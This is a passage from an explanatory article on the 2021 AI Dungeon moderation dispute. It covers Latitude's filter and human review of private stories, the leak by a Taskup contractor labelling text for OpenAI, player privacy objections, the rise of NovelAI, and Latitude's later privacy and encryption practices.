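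The "about half" in Vice is the 46.3 percent figure. The researcher used a word list to label those stories NSFW, though Vice's phrase "marked as NSFW" makes it sound as though players or Latitude had labelled them. The figure is a share of stories, not users, so the researcher was also imprecise in writing that almost half of the "userbase" was involved with NSFW stories.

The researcher did not report any count based on characters' ages, so neither percentage shows how common sexual content involving minors was. Latitude declined to tell Wired how many adventures contained sexual content of any kind, and neither Latitude nor OpenAI appears to have published a figure for content involving minors.

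The count shows how sensitive the stored stories were. The researcher compared stealing them to hacking an adult website, with the same potential for blackmail. The researcher also criticised Latitude's human review for similar reasons. Players who had written freely now had to make "a mental check" of whether their input was acceptable.

### The leak from OpenAI's labelling

OpenAI had people label samples of text to help it identify written sexual content involving children, and its labelling vendor used a company called Taskup. According to Latitude, one Taskup contractor on this project posted the roughly 100 clippings that appeared on 4chan in May 2021. Latitude says that OpenAI had shared the AI Dungeon text "without our knowledge or permission", and that Latitude never used Taskup or any other contractor for its own moderation.

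The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Nobody published it, and Latitude says it collects no personal information from players except email addresses. It says the identifying information may have come from real names and places the player typed into a story. If so, removing account details from a story is not enough to make it anonymous.

OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account of the leak. Latitude is the only source for what OpenAI's investigation found and for the statement that OpenAI stopped sending samples to the vendor. It is therefore unclear how many stories reached the labellers, how OpenAI chose them or what its contract with Latitude allowed. Latitude has an interest in blaming OpenAI, but it also criticises itself, calling its decision to wait before telling players "unnecessary, and a mistake".

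Latitude notes that players often remember the security flaw and the Taskup leak as one incident. They became public about a month apart, and fixing the flaw could not have prevented the leak, because the contractor got the text through OpenAI. Latitude's April assurance that its reviewers would stop reading wrongly flagged stories did not cover these labellers, since they did not work for Latitude.

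### The case against reading private fiction

Most of the players quoted in the press objected to Latitude reading private stories, and did not defend the prohibited ones. A player called Mimi told Wired that players felt betrayed because Latitude would read "private fictional literary content". Mimi claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, including poetry, Twilight Zone parodies and erotica. Mimi and other critics accepted that the company could police what players published. Only a published story has readers besides its author to upset or influence. An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's case study made a related point, that the children in the stories were invented, by sarcastically asking people to think of the "procedurally generated children".

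The objection was especially strong for players who used the game to work through trauma. CabbieCat, who had used it to deal with experiences of child sexual assault, told Vice that being able to pause or edit a scene at will made the game "an excellent therapeutic tool". A more accurate filter might not have helped such a player, because the rule itself could cover a story about childhood abuse. A correct flag also allowed staff to look through the player's other stories. CabbieCat felt that the changes were not meant to protect victims, and compared them to discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

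Another player had used AI Dungeon to explore sexual fantasies that his wife did not share. He told Vice that using a faulty flag to justify a further search of his stories was "an outrage".

Other players feared that the ban would grow. On the day the filter appeared, a Discord user called Wolfe#7442, quoted by Utah Business, wrote that a ban on underage content might be "perfectly acceptable to almost everyone", but worried that enforcement would be "increasingly and arbitrarily expanded over time", which made it hard to get invested in the game. OpenAI's restrictions did expand in the short term. Within weeks it was requiring Latitude to use its broader filter, and in November it banned nearly all sexual content. But Latitude's own rules for private stories did not expand as the user feared. Latitude's *What triggers the AI filter?*, a help page marked 2026, lists the sexual exploitation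 of children as the filter's only intended trigger.

### The case for acting

OpenAI and Latitude had a good answer to the argument that a private story is nobody else's business. OpenAI's model was writing much of the text and Latitude was selling the result, so both had a part in the stories that a company selling notebooks doesn't have in what its customers write. Altman's objection applies to whatever the model produces, whether or not the player shares it.

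Within days of the December 2019 launch, Walton acknowledged on Reddit that several players had sent him examples of sexual content from the model that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable", Wired reported. For these players, a filter on the model's output would have been an improvement. Walton told Vice that every technology company faced a tension between users' freedom and the safety of the community, and the players Vice interviewed agreed that Latitude had some duty to moderate.

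These are strong reasons to block the text, but they do not justify staff reading a player's other stories, because software can block a passage without showing it to anyone. The best reason for human review was that the filter was inaccurate, and without reviewers nobody would have caught wrongful flags before they led to bans. To catch them, a reviewer needed to read only the flagged passage and enough of the story to understand it. Searching the player's other stories could help Latitude find repeat offenders, but it also exposed far more private writing because of one flag from a filter that Latitude knew was unreliable.

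### Lost players and the end of human review

AI Dungeon's rating on the Google Play store, once as high as 4.8, had fallen to 2.6 by the time Utah Business wrote about the dispute, and was still dropping. Players were deliberately lowering the rating, so the fall reflects their anger but doesn't measure how many left. The moderators of an unofficial Discord server had so many messages to handle that they temporarily shut it down to get some sleep. Wired saw many claims on social media of cancelled subscriptions, but Latitude does not appear to have published subscriber numbers from before and after the filter.

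The best evidence that players left is the growth of NovelAI, a rival that started within days of the filter. Bicknell of Utah Business watched its Discord server grow from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before there was an early test version to play. NovelAI used open models that OpenAI did not control, and promised encrypted stories and freedom from censorship. CoreWeave, which rented it computing power, later reported 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers. CoreWeave's article is promotional and does not say how many of these users came from AI Dungeon, but it says NovelAI let newcomers load their old story files, which would have suited players leaving another game. For comparison, OpenAI's website credited AI Dungeon with more than 20,000 players a day that spring, according to Wired.

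Latitude ended manual moderation in August 2021 and says it did so because it agreed with players that the practice invaded their privacy. That same month, it reached an agreement with OpenAI that moved flagged requests to Latitude's own models. If OpenAI had required the human review, as Latitude says, that agreement may have allowed Latitude to stop.

In the same 2023 account, Latitude wrote that it was "deeply sorry" to the players affected. It said some of what happened had been outside its control but that it was "accountable for choosing our tech partners". By then it had parted with employees and consultants whose advice it regretted. It also promised to tell players about incidents sooner. Latitude says that when someone accessed its storage servers in August 2022, it informed players immediately and Walton answered questions on Discord.

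### Latitude's privacy promises now

Latitude now says its team reads players' inputs only with their permission, when they ask for support or submit feedback with their current prompt. It also promises that people never review cases in which the model reaches the filter's limits. Stories whose players continue past the filter's pop-up are reviewed anonymously, and these may be an exception because Latitude does not make clear whether a person reviews them.

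Latitude's *What is "Improve the AI"?* describes an optional setting that anonymously logs players' inputs and the model's outputs. Latitude may publish these logs in a dataset. The Taskup leak suggested that such text may still identify a player who has typed real names into a story.

Latitude encrypts stored stories but, according to its *How does AI Dungeon encrypt player data?*, keeps the keys on its own servers. It must also decrypt the text before sending it to a language model, which can work only with plain text. This encryption can protect stories if someone steals a copy of the database without the keys. It would probably not have prevented either exposure in 2021, because the security flaw made Latitude's servers return stories on request and the Taskup contractor had text that OpenAI had already received.

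Some other services keep encryption keys on users' devices. Latitude decided against this because players who forgot their passwords would permanently lose their stories, which it says would have happened to thousands of them. It also argues that this would add little security, since the model needs plain text anyway. But the model needs only the part of a story that the game is sending to it. If only players held the keys, Latitude's staff could not open the rest of their saved stories, which they could do in 2021 after a flag proved correct.
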